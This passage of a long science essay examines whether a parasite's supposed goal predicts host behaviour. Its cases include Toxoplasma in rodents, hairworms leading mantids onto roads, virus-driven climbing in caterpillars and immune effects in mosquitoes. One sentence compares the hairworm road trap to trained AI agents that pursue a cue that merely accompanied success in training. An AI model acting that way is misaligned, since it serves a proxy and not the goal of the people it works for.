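The fungus's own clock seems to set the time of death. Flies with mutations that made their clocks run on a 17-hour or 30-hour cycle, or stopped them, died on much the same schedule as ordinary flies. The researchers also grew the fungus without flies and found 57 genes whose activity rose and fell daily, even in darkness. Most peaked around the usual time of sunset.

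When the researchers moved the light cycle by eight hours, the deaths moved with it. An observer could have predicted this from either the goal or the clock, but the two lead to different predictions if the new light cycle uses dim red light. An observer relying on the goal would again expect deaths at the new nightfall. One who knew that the fungus has no recognisable gene for a red-light sensor would expect it to keep to the old schedule, and it did. An earlier study of the fungus's genome had already shown that the gene was missing, so the mechanism could have been used to predict this result before the experiment.

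The goal doesn't lead to any prediction about silenced neurons. Elya and colleagues found that treatments can disrupt the final walk without changing when the flies die. A drug that damages the hormone gland reduced the walking by up to 70%, and taking away the flies' sugar a day before death prevented it, but in both cases the flies died at the usual hour. The goal might lead us to expect otherwise, because it makes the walk and the hour of death look like parts of one plan.

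Knowing the mechanism makes this less surprising, since the walking depends on the fly's neurons and gland while the hour depends on the fungus's clock. But researchers worked out much of that mechanism from these same experiments. The comparison is fairest for the gland and the red light, where they had independent reasons for a prediction.

### Whether the place or the hour is better supported

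The prediction about where hosts die is better supported than the one about when, mainly because researchers have tested whether the place of death benefits the fungus. The evidence on timing is good for only one of the three checks, whether illness alone would produce the same result. Elya and colleagues found that flies dying of hunger or thirst had no final burst of walking and did not die at a particular time of day, so dying at sunset is not common to all dying flies.

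The hour of biting or death does worse on the other two checks. Biologists knew when the ants bit and when the flies died before they explained either by what the fungus needs, and the timing experiments did not measure whether a different hour would have led to fewer new infections. Researchers could test this with flies kept in constant light, where infected flies die at all hours. They could put flies that died in the morning and flies that died at sunset outdoors straight after death, and count how many healthy flies each group infects.

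Andersen and colleagues expected the ant to die where growing conditions are good, because the fungus has to grow in the dead ant. They already knew of patches with many dead ants near the ground, so they were not predicting the behavior of an unobserved host. Their expectation could still have proved wrong, but when the bodies were moved, the fungus did not grow as well elsewhere. Illness also poorly explains where the ants die, because ants that simply collapsed would end up on the ground, where dead ants quickly disappear.

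This evidence supports a fairly rough prediction, that the ant should die near the ground but not on it. Andersen and colleagues did not move any ants to the south side of a sapling or from a height of 25 centimetres to 80, so their experiment doesn't show that the fungus gains anything from the finer details of where the ants die.

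## Changes in the host that do the parasite no good

The changes considered so far might help the parasite. Infected hosts also change in other ways, and we can learn little about those changes from the parasite's supposed goal. "The fluke wants to get into a sheep" describes the outcome that selection favoured. To produce it, the parasite has to act through some nerve, hormone or immune reaction, which usually also does other jobs in the host.

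Suppose a parasite makes a mouse bolder by raising one of its hormones. If the same hormone affects appetite and mating, the mouse will also eat and mate differently, whether or not the parasite benefits. Selection can favour raising the hormone as long as the parasite gains more from the boldness than it loses from the other changes. We would need to know which hormone it was to predict those other changes.

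Some side effects are useless to the parasite, such as an infected mouse's increased interest in sniffing apples. Others harm the parasite, as when illness kills the host before a predator finds it. A parasite may also change an animal it can't spread from, and selection can't have favoured the change for its effects in that animal.

### The claim that infected rodents lose only their fear of cats

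*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in the gut of cats and their wild relatives. An infected cat sheds tough capsules called oocysts in its droppings, and rodents and other warm-blooded animals swallow them. In these animals the parasite forms long-lasting cysts, often in the brain and muscles, and a cat that eats the animal becomes infected. People usually explain the behavior of infected rodents by saying that the parasite wants a cat to eat them. If so, the rodents should lose their fear of cats but keep their other fears, which protect the parasite until a cat eats its host.

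Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific*, tested how infected rodents respond to bobcat urine. They tracked male rats, one at a time, for an hour in a circular arena with bobcat urine in one quarter and rabbit urine in another. Of the time they spent in those two quarters, ten uninfected rats spent about 35% on the bobcat side, and ten infected rats about 61%. In female mice, the figures were 14% for eight uninfected animals and 44% for 13 infected ones. Since 50% would mean no preference, the infected rats were mildly attracted to the bobcat urine, while the infected mice had mostly stopped avoiding it.

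The researchers then looked for other changes. Infected rats learned to fear a tone that came with an electric shock, and later lost that fear, much as uninfected rats did (15 infected, 18 uninfected). Infected rats also behaved normally in an open arena (15 of each) and found a hidden platform in a water tank as quickly as uninfected rats did (six infected, eight uninfected). Infected and uninfected mice were equally wary of food with an unfamiliar smell. Vyas and colleagues concluded that the parasite affects the fear of cats and very little else.

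A moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. The choice of rabbit urine is a bigger problem, because rabbits don't eat rats, so a rat that had lost its fear of every predator would have behaved the same way in that arena. Vyas and colleagues write that infected animals still avoid dog urine, but they describe no such test in their methods or results. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats*, likewise state that infection leaves the response to other predators' smells unchanged.

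One result fits the goal badly even if the change is specific to cats. When the researchers replaced the urine with a towel a cat had slept near and a collar it had worn for a month, infected rats avoided that quarter almost completely, as uninfected rats did. Each group had only five rats, but if the parasite's goal is to be eaten by a cat, we wouldn't expect an infected rat to like a few drops of bobcat urine and still avoid the strong smell of a real cat.

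### Mice that also approached a rat

Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) came to the opposite conclusion in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*. They infected male mice and gave them a longer series of tests. The groups in the tests of anxiety, curiosity and sociability ranged from 7 to 30 uninfected mice and 8 to 37 infected mice.

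Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised, cross-shaped walkway, which mice normally avoid. When an experimenter rested a gloved hand in the cage, they soon touched and explored it, while uninfected mice tried to bury it or rattled their tails. Infected mice also investigated a metal cube, an apple and an unfamiliar mouse with about equal interest, while uninfected mice clearly preferred the other mouse. It is hard to see how this lack of preference could benefit the parasite.

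To test whether the loss of fear was specific to cats, the researchers gave each mouse ten minutes in an arena whose four chambers held bobcat urine, fox urine, guinea pig urine and the mouse's own bedding. Infected mice left their bedding more readily than uninfected mice and spent more time with the fox and guinea pig urine, but showed no particular attraction to the bobcat urine. Uninfected mice investigated all three urines about equally, which makes the test less decisive. If they weren't noticeably afraid of the bobcat urine in that arena, there was little fear for infection to remove.

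A test with a live predator gave a clearer result. Boillat and colleagues placed an anaesthetised rat, a natural enemy of mice, in the open half of a two-chamber arena. Uninfected mice stayed in the hiding place, while infected mice were more willing to come out. The two groups had spent similar amounts of time in the open before the rat was added, so general restlessness doesn't explain the difference.

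The mice with the most cysts in their brains had changed the most and had higher levels of the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. In infected brains, 1,663 of about 14,500 active genes had at least doubled or halved their activity, and many of those that became more active belong to the immune system. The researchers mapped the cysts in five brains and found them scattered unevenly, mostly in the cortex, and not concentrated in the regions that handle fear of predators. The researchers suggest that widespread inflammation causes the mice to lose their fear.

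That evidence is largely correlational, and heavier infections increase all the things being correlated. Boillat and colleagues tested whether proteins that the parasite releases into the host's cells cause the changes in behavior, using mutant parasites that can't release them. Mice infected with these mutants behaved almost normally, but the mutants also formed very few cysts. A third mutant released the proteins as usual but formed few cysts, and mice infected with it also behaved normally. So the proteins are not enough to change behavior without a heavy infection, though they might still contribute when the infection is heavy.

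### Why the two experiments disagree

In *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021) sort earlier studies by how specific the change in behavior was. In some studies, infection mainly reduced the fear of cats. In others, it caused a wider loss of caution, including a greater tendency to enter traps that do not resemble cats. In a third group, the change was more like a general illness. Tong and colleagues attribute much of this variety to the combination of parasite strain and host. They argue that mild strains in rats cause less illness and narrower changes than virulent "type I" strains in inbred mice.

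They give Boillat and colleagues' study as an example of the second combination, but it used a type II strain, which they class as less virulent. The choice of animal may matter more. *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, published in 2025, argues that mice are a poor model for manipulation because the infection causes such general damage in them, while rats resist it better. This would explain Boillat and colleagues' results but wouldn't help the original prediction much, because cats eat a great many mice, and a parasite that wanted to reach cats should therefore have an effect in mice that we can recognise.

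The studies may disagree partly because the researchers recorded different behaviour. In an open arena, Boillat and colleagues' infected mice covered no more ground than uninfected ones and spent less time in the middle, which by itself would suggest more anxiety. Their boldness showed in how much they reared up and sniffed around the edges. Vyas and colleagues recorded their rats' distance, speed and position, but did not report rearing or sniffing and did not use a raised walkway. Their rats could have been more curious in ways they didn't measure.

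Boillat and colleagues' mice were also more heavily infected. Even those classed as lightly infected had about 200 cysts, compared with an average of 80 in Vyas and colleagues' mice, although the counting methods may not be comparable. Heavier infection could explain why the change was broader, but not why Vyas and colleagues' mice lost their aversion to bobcat urine at all, since Boillat and colleagues found almost normal behaviour in mice with few cysts. In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found that mice still failed to avoid cat urine after clearing most of the parasites, so whatever removes the fear may happen early in the infection and have a lasting effect.

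Work on mechanisms hasn't settled the matter. Tong and colleagues report that an anti-inflammatory drug, guanabenz, reduces the behavioural effects, which is better evidence for inflammation than a correlation. But they also describe a different route in male rats, in which the parasite invades the testes and raises testosterone production, reducing fear. Castrated rats do not change when infected, and testosterone put directly into the brain has effects like those of the infection. Nobody knows how the parasite changes females, which have no testes.

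The two mechanisms lead to different side effects. We would expect inflammation to cause a broad disturbance that gets worse with the number of cysts, and testosterone to change mating. *Host Manipulation by Parasites* (2016) lists a study in which healthy female rats preferred infected males. Nobody could have predicted that preference from the description "it wants a cat to eat the rat".

Even a loss of fear limited to cats would not prove manipulation. *Eimeria vermiformis* lives in the gut of mice and needs no other host, so it gains nothing when a cat eats the mouse. Yet both Vyas and colleagues and Boillat and colleagues point out that mice infected with it also avoid cats less. This by-product of infection looks just like the loss of fear in rodents infected with *Toxoplasma*, the most famous example of manipulation in mammals.

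### Whether the parasite needs a cat

Boillat and colleagues argue that a general loss of fear could still be an adaptation in the parasite, because a fearless mouse is easier for a cat to catch and because *Toxoplasma* can also pass from one animal to another without a cat. A fox or rat that eats an infected mouse can pick up the cysts and become a new host, although the parasite can't reproduce sexually in it.

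The earlier formula can take account of this. Let *v* be the value to the parasite of getting into one of these other predators, as a fraction of the value of getting into a cat. If *q* is the daily death rate from cats, *w* the rate from the other predators and *o* the rate from everything else, the expected value of an infected mouse is

(*q* + *vw*) / (*q* + *w* + *o*),

measured in cats reached. With the same invented rates as before (0.02, 0.06 and 0.02) and *v* at 0.25, a parasite that does nothing gets 0.35. Tripling predation by every predator raises this to 0.40, and tripling predation by cats alone raises it to 0.54, so the specific change is better. If *v* is 0.9, the general change gives 0.85 and the specific one only 0.81. At these rates, the general change is better whenever *v* is above 0.75.

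The prediction therefore depends on how much the parasite gains from a cat that it couldn't get elsewhere, and sceptics have focused on this question. Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013) argue in a short opinion article, *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii*, that cats and sexual reproduction may not be essential to the parasite. If it can persist without them, selection for reaching a cat may have been too weak to produce manipulation. They are also unconvinced by the evidence that the altered behaviour increases transmission to cats.

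Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, gives reasons to think that cats do matter. The parasite can recombine its genes sexually only in cats, and only cats shed the oocysts that infect plant-eating animals, which can't become infected by eating meat. Tong and colleagues doubt that recombination benefits the parasite but accept that the oocysts do, since cats shed them in huge numbers and they survive well outdoors. This seems a good reply to the stronger version of Worth and colleagues' argument, because a parasite that can survive without cats may still leave far more descendants with them.

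Tong and colleagues say it is unknown whether cats eat more rodents infected with Toxoplasma than uninfected ones. This is the most important figure, and the equivalent is also missing for the lancet fluke. Vyas and colleagues had called a direct test ethically doubtful, since it would mean letting cats kill the animals. The evidence therefore comes from how rodents behave around urine, collars and sleeping rats.

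### Chimpanzees, hyenas, wolves and people

*Toxoplasma* infects many animals that cats rarely or never eat, and some that large cats do eat. In 2016, Poirotte and colleagues reported that infected captive chimpanzees had lost their aversion to leopard urine. Leopards hunt chimpanzees, so this is one of the better results outside rodents for describing the parasite's goal as reaching cats in particular. It doesn't show that the parasite evolved to do this in apes, because an effect that evolved in other prey might carry over to chimpanzees.

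Gering and colleagues (2021) found that infected hyena cubs in Kenya came closer to lions than uninfected cubs did, and that lions killed more of them. Lions are cats, so these deaths fit the parasite's supposed goal of getting into a cat if the lion eats the cub. But lions often leave the hyenas they kill uneaten, and then the parasite dies with the cub. Meyer and colleagues (2022) found that infected wolves in Yellowstone were more likely to leave their pack and more likely to become pack leaders. Neither change has any obvious connection with being eaten by a cougar.

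These animals caught the parasite naturally, so it is hard to tell whether infection changed their behavior or their behavior led to infection. A bold cub may encounter more lion droppings, and a wolf that roams may cross more cougar territory. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive* has the same problem. Its title gives its main result ("seropositive" means having antibodies that indicate infection), but deer that approach people might become infected because they feed where there are pet cats. Studies of laboratory rodents avoid this problem because researchers choose which animals to infect.

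Cats so rarely eat people today that a parasite in a human host has practically no chance of reaching a cat. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* nevertheless reports that infected men found the smell of cats more attractive than uninfected men did, while infected women found it less attractive than uninfected women did. Anyone who explained the men's result by saying that the parasite wants to reach a cat would have to explain why it wanted the opposite for women. If the effect runs partly through testosterone, a difference between the sexes is less surprising, but nobody could have predicted from that alone that women would respond in the opposite direction.

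### What restating the goal gives up

After each of these results, someone can reword the goal description to fit. If infected mice approach a rat, the parasite wants *any* carnivore to eat them. If infected wolves take over packs, the parasite wants its host to take risks of all kinds. If the parasite alters people, it still wants to reach a cat, by a method that worked in our ancestors. If female rats prefer infected males, the parasite wants to spread by mating. This last description is not absurd, since Tong and colleagues note that the parasite occurs in rat semen.

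Any of these versions could be true, but each new wording rules out less. The first version, that the parasite wants a cat to eat the rodent, ruled out a general loss of fear, so Boillat and colleagues could test it. "It wants its host to take risks" rules out very little except a host that becomes more cautious. It also predicts nearly the same behaviour as an inflamed brain would produce, whereas a goal should lead us to expect something that illness would not.

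The change from "a cat" to "any carnivore" is more defensible than the others, because it comes from the life cycle. Biologists already knew that the parasite could also pass between animals other than cats when one ate another. Anyone who had started from the whole life cycle would have been less confident that the fear must be specific to cats. But the parasite can also pass from an infected mother to her young, which works best if the mother stays alive and breeds. Anyone who had started from that route would have predicted a cautious rodent. We have no figures for how much each of the three routes contributes, so we can't tell from the life cycle which goal to attribute to the parasite.

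A restated goal can regain some predictive content if it leads to a prediction about a different case. *Neospora caninum* is a close relative of *Toxoplasma* that reproduces sexually in dogs and their relatives. If parasites of this kind remove the fear of the predator they need, mice with *Neospora* should lose their fear of foxes. Boillat and colleagues infected mice with it, and the mice avoided predator smells much as uninfected mice did. But the infected mice had few cysts, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea. Repeating the test in animals that *Neospora* infects heavily would be more useful than reinterpreting the mouse results again. Worth and colleagues have also called for studies of how parasite strain, host species and sex combine to alter behaviour. Such studies would show where a prediction should hold before anyone tests it.

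### Fifteen changes in one crustacean

*Toxoplasma* is not unusual in altering many things at once. Cézilly, Perrot-Minnot and Rigaud (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict in host manipulation*, count at least 15 changes in the freshwater crustacean *Gammarus pulex* when it carries *Pomphorhynchus laevis*, an acanthocephalan worm that matures in fish. Infected gammarids no longer avoid light, and the parasite shows through their skin as an orange spot. They also use less oxygen, store more glycogen (a reserve of sugar), and have weaker immune defences and more serotonin activity in the brain.

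If the parasite wants a fish to eat the gammarid, the changes in colour and attraction to light make sense, because both should make the gammarid easier to see. The extra glycogen and lower oxygen use have no clear connection with being eaten by a fish. Weaker immunity might even harm the parasite, if another infection kills the gammarid before a fish eats it. These changes could also share a cause. Cézilly and colleagues ask whether the many effects of an infection have separate causes or a single one, such as a change in brain chemistry.

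Some changes probably happen because the parasite takes energy from its host. In a freshwater isopod infected with another acanthocephalan, about 21% of the energy available for growth and reproduction goes into the parasite, and none goes into the isopod's own reproduction. Losing that much energy might be enough to stop a host from breeding, so we may not need to say that the parasite wants it to stop and save the energy.

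Fish do eat more of the infected gammarids, and researchers first concluded from a series of experiments that the colour and the response to light were both responsible. Later experiments separated each trait from the infection. In one, researchers painted uninfected gammarids to look infected, and the colour did not make fish catch more of them. In another, researchers altered the response to light and tested predation under bright and dim light, and found that this trait did not explain the extra deaths either.

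Attributing a goal to the parasite had helped researchers choose what to test first. With 15 changes there are 105 possible pairs and thousands of larger combinations, too many for any laboratory to test. Yet the two traits that looked most designed to attract fish had no effect by themselves. The same reasoning is largely untested in a more famous animal, the snail whose tentacles swell and pulse with the larvae of *Leucochloridium*, a fluke that matures in birds. The tentacles look like caterpillars, and infected snails also climb higher and move towards light. According to Cézilly and colleagues, there is no direct evidence that birds eat more of these snails.

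Two explanations remain for the gammarids. Fish may catch more of the infected ones only when several changes occur together. Researchers could test this by giving uninfected gammarids the colour, the altered response to light, both or neither, and checking whether those with both die more often than expected from the two separate effects. Alternatively, infected gammarids may simply be weak and slow to escape. Researchers could test this by offering fish infected and uninfected gammarids that escape at the same speed. If weakness is the whole explanation, the fish should take equal numbers of each.

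## Cues and host responses that pass for goals

As the gammarids show, a prediction can be right even when the description behind it is wrong. Sometimes the host is following a *cue*, a physical signal such as light or smell that usually leads to the place the parasite needs. In other cases, the parasite happens to benefit from the host's own response to injury or infection. Either way, the parasite's supposed goal will seem to explain what the host does until somebody separates the cue from the place or causes the same response without a parasite.

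### Mantids that walk onto roads

Hairworms grow up inside land insects and mate in water. Their larvae infect young water insects and return to land when those insects become adults, so a pool that dries up before then is of little use to them. The description "the worm wants to get into water" doesn't distinguish such a pool from one that lasts.

Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, studied how infected mantids might find such water. These mantids live in trees. Earlier work showed that infected ones move towards horizontally polarised light. Light is polarised when its waves vibrate mostly in one direction, and smooth, level surfaces such as water reflect a lot of horizontally polarised light. Deep water with a dark surface should polarise light more strongly than shallow, bright water.

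The researchers measured 30 bodies of water in places where hairworms live. Polarisation averaged 38% at permanent water and 13% at temporary water. Their brightness overlapped too much to tell them apart. In a choice test, the more strongly a light was polarised, the more likely infected mantids were to go to it. The researchers then put four pools with polarisation of 2%, 23%, 43% and 61% in a greenhouse 20 metres long. Infected mantids entered the strongly polarising pools more often than the 2% pool. The pools also differed in depth, so this test alone can't show which property attracted the mantids, but the choice test used only light.

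The goal description was useful here because asking what the worm needs led to the correct prediction that infected mantids would prefer the kind of water that lasts. We would have had no particular reason to expect that preference if we had known only that infected mantids like polarised light.

But asphalt is also smooth and dark. Its polarisation averaged 30%, with readings from 16% to 57%. In the researchers' statistical model, water with 23% polarisation is equally likely to be permanent or temporary. If the readings follow a bell curve, about 93% of permanent waters exceed that level, compared with fewer than a fifth of temporary waters and about three-quarters of roads. A mantid that approached everything above 23% would often approach roads by mistake, though it would seldom make a mistake in a forest without them.

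Over 80% of the mantids that Sawada and colleagues collected on roads in Taiwan and Japan were infected, compared with under 20% of those in trees. If the mantids in trees are typical of the population, an infected mantid was at least 16 times as likely as an uninfected one to be found on a road. That could happen if infected mantids wander more and are easy to see on asphalt. To check, the researchers laid out one asphalt surface and three cement ones in the greenhouse. The infected mantids walked more on the asphalt, which polarised light more strongly than any of the cement. Asphalt and cement also differ in other ways, so a better test would use a single material and change only how strongly it polarises light.

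The mistake kills the worms, and in Osaka the researchers found more than 100 dead hairworms along about 500 metres of road in 2021, and again in 2022. Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap* because people have changed the surroundings so that a cue that once led to good choices now leads to bad ones. Sawada and colleagues don't know whether the deaths are reducing hairworm numbers or whether the worms will evolve a way out.

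We could have predicted the walk onto asphalt from the cue, but not from any version of the worm's goal that mentions water. Dennett's argument for the intentional stance doesn't cover roads, because they are too recent. Trained AI agents can go wrong in a similar way, by learning to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training.

### Crickets that enter water without looking for it

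Saying that a hairworm's goal is to reach water also doesn't explain what happens inside the host. One plausible idea is that hairworms make their hosts thirsty. Earlier work had found that the brains of infected crickets were low in taurine, which helps regulate the brain's water balance.

In *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*, Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) compared infected house crickets with uninfected ones that had gone 48 hours without water. Each cricket could explore a Y-shaped maze with a trough of water at the end of one arm and an empty trough at the end of the other. Neither the infected nor the thirsty crickets chose the arm with water more often than expected by chance.

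Thirsty and infected crickets were both more likely than ordinary crickets to interact with the water once they reached it. The thirsty crickets put their heads in, often for more than five seconds, but were no more likely than ordinary crickets to get in completely. Every infected cricket that interacted with the water got in completely. If thirst explained the infected crickets' behavior, they should have acted more like the thirsty ones.

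The researchers also compared proteins in the crickets' blood. Infection changed the levels of 27 proteins and dehydration changed 17, with no overlap. This is weaker evidence against thirst than the difference in behaviour, because the researchers detected 388 proteins in the dehydration samples but only 134 in the infection samples. They may have been unable to measure many of the proteins that dehydration changed in the infected crickets.

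The maze result also limits what goal we can attribute to the worm. Saying that the worm wants to reach water suggests that an infected cricket will look for water, but these crickets didn't head for it from a metre away. Coates and colleagues discuss an older proposal that would explain this, in which infection first makes a cricket move erratically, making it more likely to come across water, and then makes it enter any water it meets. They also point out that the maze may have lacked a cue that crickets use outdoors, and that this species may not be a natural host of the worm.

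Mermithid worms also have to leave their hosts in water or wet ground. *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects* (Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study of a mermithid in sandhoppers, small crustaceans that burrow in beaches. Infected sandhoppers had more concentrated body fluids and dug down to wetter sand, so thirst may have driven them. If so, two kinds of worm with much the same attributed goal produce similar behaviour by different means, and giving the host plenty to drink might prevent the behaviour in one case but not the other.

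Bhattarai and colleagues studied earwigs with a different mermithid. They found six genes whose activity changed between early and late infection, and 233 that changed between late infection and entry into water. Some of these changes may cause the earwig to enter the water, but others may be effects of getting wet or losing the worm, because the researchers didn't freeze the earwigs until a worm was coming out of them.

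### Caterpillars lit from below

Some viruses make caterpillars climb before they die. The dead caterpillar then liquefies, and the virus can spread over more of the leaves below if the body is high on the plant. If we describe the virus as having the goal of making its host die high up, we would expect infected caterpillars to climb no matter where the light is.

In 2014, van Houte and colleagues tested this in caterpillars of the moth *Spodoptera exigua*. Infected caterpillars died high up when the light was above them, but low down when it was below them or they were in the dark. The virus seems to exploit a cue that works well outdoors, where the brightest light nearly always comes from above.

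The caterpillars can climb in complete darkness if they had light from above several hours earlier, so they do not simply follow whatever light they can see. In *Timely trigger of caterpillar zombie behaviour*, Han, van Houte and colleagues (2018) switched the light off at different times after infection, with about 60 infected caterpillars in each treatment. The caterpillars needed light from above only between 43 and 50 hours after infection, although they climb between 57 and 67 hours. Han and colleagues suggest that the light switches on some process in the caterpillar, or that the caterpillar somehow retains the direction of the light.

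Infected caterpillars still climbed when the lights went out at 50 hours. The goal correctly predicts this, whereas a crude version of the mechanism, that infected caterpillars move towards light, predicts that they would stay low.

Dobson, Auld and Tinsley (2015), in *Insufficient evidence of infection-induced phototactic behaviour in Spodoptera exigua*, doubted that the virus changes the response to light at all. They pointed out that the 2014 experiment had not lit any uninfected caterpillars from below. Healthy caterpillars also climb at certain times, so a virus that killed its host during one of those climbs would leave the body high on the plant without changing the caterpillar's behaviour. van Houte, van Oers and colleagues (2015), in *Baculovirus infection triggers a positive phototactic response in caterpillars*, replied that the critics had relied on "unwarranted assumptions".

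Bhattarai, Bhattarai and colleagues (2018) later made the missing comparison in another caterpillar, the cotton bollworm. In *Effect of Different Light Spectrum in Helicoverpa armigera Larvae*, they lit infected and uninfected caterpillars from above or from below. Infected caterpillars died lower with light from below than in the dark, while uninfected caterpillars' climbing didn't differ between the light treatments. *Phototransduction and circadian entrainment are the key pathways in the signaling mechanism* reports the same pattern in infected gypsy moth caterpillars, which died at an average height of 31 centimetres with light from above, 9 in the dark and 2 with light from below.

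It is hard to see how killing caterpillars during a natural climb could produce that difference between darkness and light from below. But the bollworm comparison has a flaw that Dobson and colleagues had already criticised in the 2014 study. The researchers recorded the height of infected caterpillars at death, but measured uninfected ones twice a day until they pupated. There is good evidence that infected caterpillars follow the direction of light, but less direct evidence that healthy ones don't.

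Blue light from above had the strongest effect on infected bollworms, while UVB, a part of ultraviolet light that can damage the virus, had none. Sunlight contains both, so a caterpillar climbing towards the blue light is also exposed to UVB. This doesn't fit the idea that the virus wants to avoid harmful light.

### Mosquitoes that change without the parasite

A mosquito is most at risk of dying when it looks for blood and feeds. As with the worms in copepods, the goal attributed to the malaria parasite therefore predicts that the mosquito will seek people and animals less often at first, and more often once the parasite is infective. The mosquito's choice between people and animals is a separate question, and the parasite did not seem to affect that choice in the test with people and calves.

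Cator, George and colleagues (2013) tested the prediction in *‘Manipulation’ without the parasite*, using the mosquito *Anopheles stephensi* and a rodent malaria parasite. They let some mosquitoes feed on infected mice and others on uninfected ones. In one test, they released mosquitoes into a five-metre mesh enclosure with a person at the far end. In another, they used a short tube to connect a mosquito's cage to a cage containing a person's hand. In both tests, mosquitoes that had fed on infected mice approached the person less often than controls of the same age while the parasites were immature, and more often once the parasites were infective.

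The mosquitoes' sense of smell changed in the same way. Cator and colleagues recorded the electrical response of the palps, small organs near the mouth, to a chemical in the odor of host animals. After an infected meal, the response was weaker than in controls from day 4 to about day 11 and stronger after day 14, partly because the controls' response declined with age.

So far, the goal had correctly predicted both halves of the change. But when the researchers dissected the mosquitoes, they found no parasites in some that had drunk infected blood, and these had changed as much as the others. A few may have had infections too light to see under a microscope. Cator and colleagues therefore tried to produce the change without malaria parasites.

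The researchers fed mosquitoes uninfected blood and then injected some with 200,000 heat-killed *E. coli*, which provoke the immune system but can't multiply. They injected others with sterile fluid, chilled a third group as they had the injected mosquitoes but didn't inject it, and left a fourth alone. A fifth group fed on malaria-infected blood. The researchers tested each group about a week after the meal and again about a week later.

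Mosquitoes with dead bacteria and those that had drunk infected blood approached the hand more often in the second test than in the first. The chilled and untouched mosquitoes approached it less often, and those injected with sterile fluid showed no clear change. Dead bacteria cannot have the goal of keeping the mosquito alive until they mature, so the pattern can occur without a parasite that has a goal.

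The change in the bacteria group did not differ significantly from the change in either the malaria group or the sterile-injection group, although those two groups clearly differed from each other. Injury may therefore account for part of the change in the bacteria group, and malaria parasites may have an additional effect of their own. Cator and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility of manipulation, but thought it unlikely that the parasites control the mosquito by constantly releasing some substance in its brain.

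A second set of experiments helped to explain how an immune reaction could alter feeding. Cator, Pietri and colleagues (2015), in *Immune response and insulin signalling alter mosquito feeding behaviour*, injected mosquitoes with dead bacteria immediately, two days or four days after a blood meal. Only the immediate injection changed the mosquitoes' behaviour. Mosquitoes given more bacteria responded less to a person in the first week and more in the third. The researchers think that the mosquito may have to divide its resources between digesting blood, making eggs and fighting infection.

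The researchers then measured two insulin-like peptides, small signalling proteins, in the mosquito's gut. In mosquitoes injected with dead bacteria, the genes for both peptides were less active when the mosquitoes were avoiding people and more active when they were seeking them. The same happened in mosquitoes infected with the human parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*. To test whether the peptides affect feeding, the researchers blocked their production. With one peptide blocked, 43% of mosquitoes took a blood meal, and with the other blocked, 56% did, compared with 67% of controls.

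That links the peptides to the early drop in feeding. It is weaker evidence about the later rise, because the researchers did not test whether increasing the peptides would make mosquitoes feed more. They still thought the simplest explanation was a response by the mosquito, since they had found no mechanism specific to malaria.

The mosquito result shows that a host reaction that starts with infection and runs its course can change direction at about the time a parasite matures, so good timing alone is not definitive evidence of manipulation. Biologists often treat it as strong evidence, and Dobson and colleagues wrote that a behavioural change at a specific time that favours the parasite "can provide definitive evidence".

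The staggered infections in copepods don't fully rule this out either. A copepod that has carried a tapeworm for seven days has also been reacting to it for seven days. The breeding experiment showed that inherited differences among the worms affect the copepod's behaviour, but they might do so partly by provoking stronger or weaker reactions. Researchers could check by exposing copepods to dead tapeworm material and seeing whether their activity falls and then recovers on the usual schedule.

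### Wasps with a piece of nylon inside them

An accident in another laboratory raised the same problem with *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives inside paper wasps. Infected worker wasps abandon their nests and gather in groups, where the parasites mate. These workers survive the winter and join other nests in spring, where the parasite can infect the young. Popular accounts call them zombies.

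*Zombies without puppeteers*, by the biologist Philip Starks (2026), describes an experiment meant to measure how much fighting off a parasite burdens the host. Researchers put a sterile piece of nylon two millimetres long into the abdomens of worker wasps. They anaesthetised, weighed and prodded control wasps but gave them no implant. In an outdoor enclosure with 13 pairs of nestmates, 6 of the 13 implanted wasps deserted, compared with 1 of the 13 controls. Implanted wasps also seemed to use less energy.

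Starks warns that the archive is incomplete. A surviving spreadsheet confirms how many wasps deserted, but the energy measurements survive only as figures and notes. An old presentation gives a p-value of 0.04 for the desertions, but the file with the calculation is missing. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives about 0.07 for the same counts if we ignore the pairing. Starks presents the results as a reason for further experiments, and they are too weak to support much more.

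The control wasps were never punctured, so we can't tell whether the implanted wasps deserted because of the wound or the nylon. Desertion is also only the first step, and the experiment does not show that nylon would make a wasp join a group, live through the winter or enter another nest.

Still, uninfected wasps do each of these things in some circumstances. Some females that emerge early leave the nest, gather with others and survive the winter, and some later take over nests that other wasps began. Earlier work found that gene activity in the brains of infected workers shifts towards the pattern seen in future queens. The parasite may not have to create a new sequence of behaviour if it can trigger one the wasp already has.

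### Passive manipulation as a null model

Starks uses the term *passive manipulation* for cases where the host's existing response to injury or infection benefits the parasite, without any special signal from the parasite. In active manipulation, the parasite produces a specific signal, such as a hormone or a nerve chemical, that changes the host's behaviour in a way that benefits the parasite.

Starks proposes passive manipulation as a null model, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out. The reasoning resembles Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology against explaining an action by a higher mental ability when a lower one is enough. Likewise, if an ordinary reaction to injury would make a wasp leave its nest, we should not assume that *Xenos* has a special means of making it leave. To claim that it does, biologists would have to show an effect that an ordinary injury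 can't produce.

This is a sensible place to start, but it does not make passive manipulation more likely in any particular case. Natural selection may still have affected the parasite, by favouring parasites that make good use of a response they did not create.

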